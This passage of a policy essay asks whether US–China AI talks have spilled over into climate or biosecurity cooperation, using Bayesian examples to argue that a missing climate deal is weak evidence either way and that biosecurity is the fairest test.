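In a September 2025 speech to the UN, Trump offered AI to help enforce the biological weapons ban and also called climate change "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". Trust helps when two governments want the same thing but each fears the other will cheat. An American president who thought there was no climate problem to solve would refuse to sign a climate agreement even if he was certain that China would keep it.

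The Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterms have not removed this obstacle, because Congress can hold hearings and change budgets but cannot make a president negotiate with Beijing. Eco-Business' *Democratic midterm wins may boost COP31 hopes* reports that the results might encourage other countries to press for stronger commitments on fossil fuels, but that observers expected little immediate effect.

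The absence of a climate agreement is weak evidence against carry-over if an agreement was unlikely anyway. Suppose that American politics has reduced the chance of a US–China climate agreement in a given year to 1%, and that carry-over from successful AI talks would double it to 2%. The chance of no agreement is then 98% with carry-over and 99% without it. If no agreement follows, someone who began with even odds on carry-over should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 49.7%.

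Now suppose that both governments are willing, and that the chance of an agreement is 30% without carry-over and 60% with it. The chance of no agreement is then 70% without carry-over and 40% with it, so if no agreement follows, the estimated probability of carry-over falls to about 36%. Carry-over is equally strong in both examples, doubling the chance of an agreement, but researchers have a reasonable chance of noticing its absence only in the second.

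The absence of climate cooperation in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence for or against any of the theories. The lack of movement on natural outbreaks is slightly more informative, because distrust of China is part of the reason Washington left the WHO. But the AI talks have given the United States hardly any new reason to trust Chinese reports, since China does not appear to have sent any through the incident channel.

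Biosecurity is the fairest test of spillover from the AI talks. Trump has publicly promised to act on biological weapons, Bessent wants to keep advanced models from terrorists, and China would be as exposed to an engineered pathogen as anyone else. Its silence so far is weak evidence against spillover, but the dialogue has had only one publicly known round since it resumed. If the two governments exchange model-testing methods but still have not discussed DNA sellers or laboratories after a year or two, it will be much harder to argue that the AI talks needed more time.
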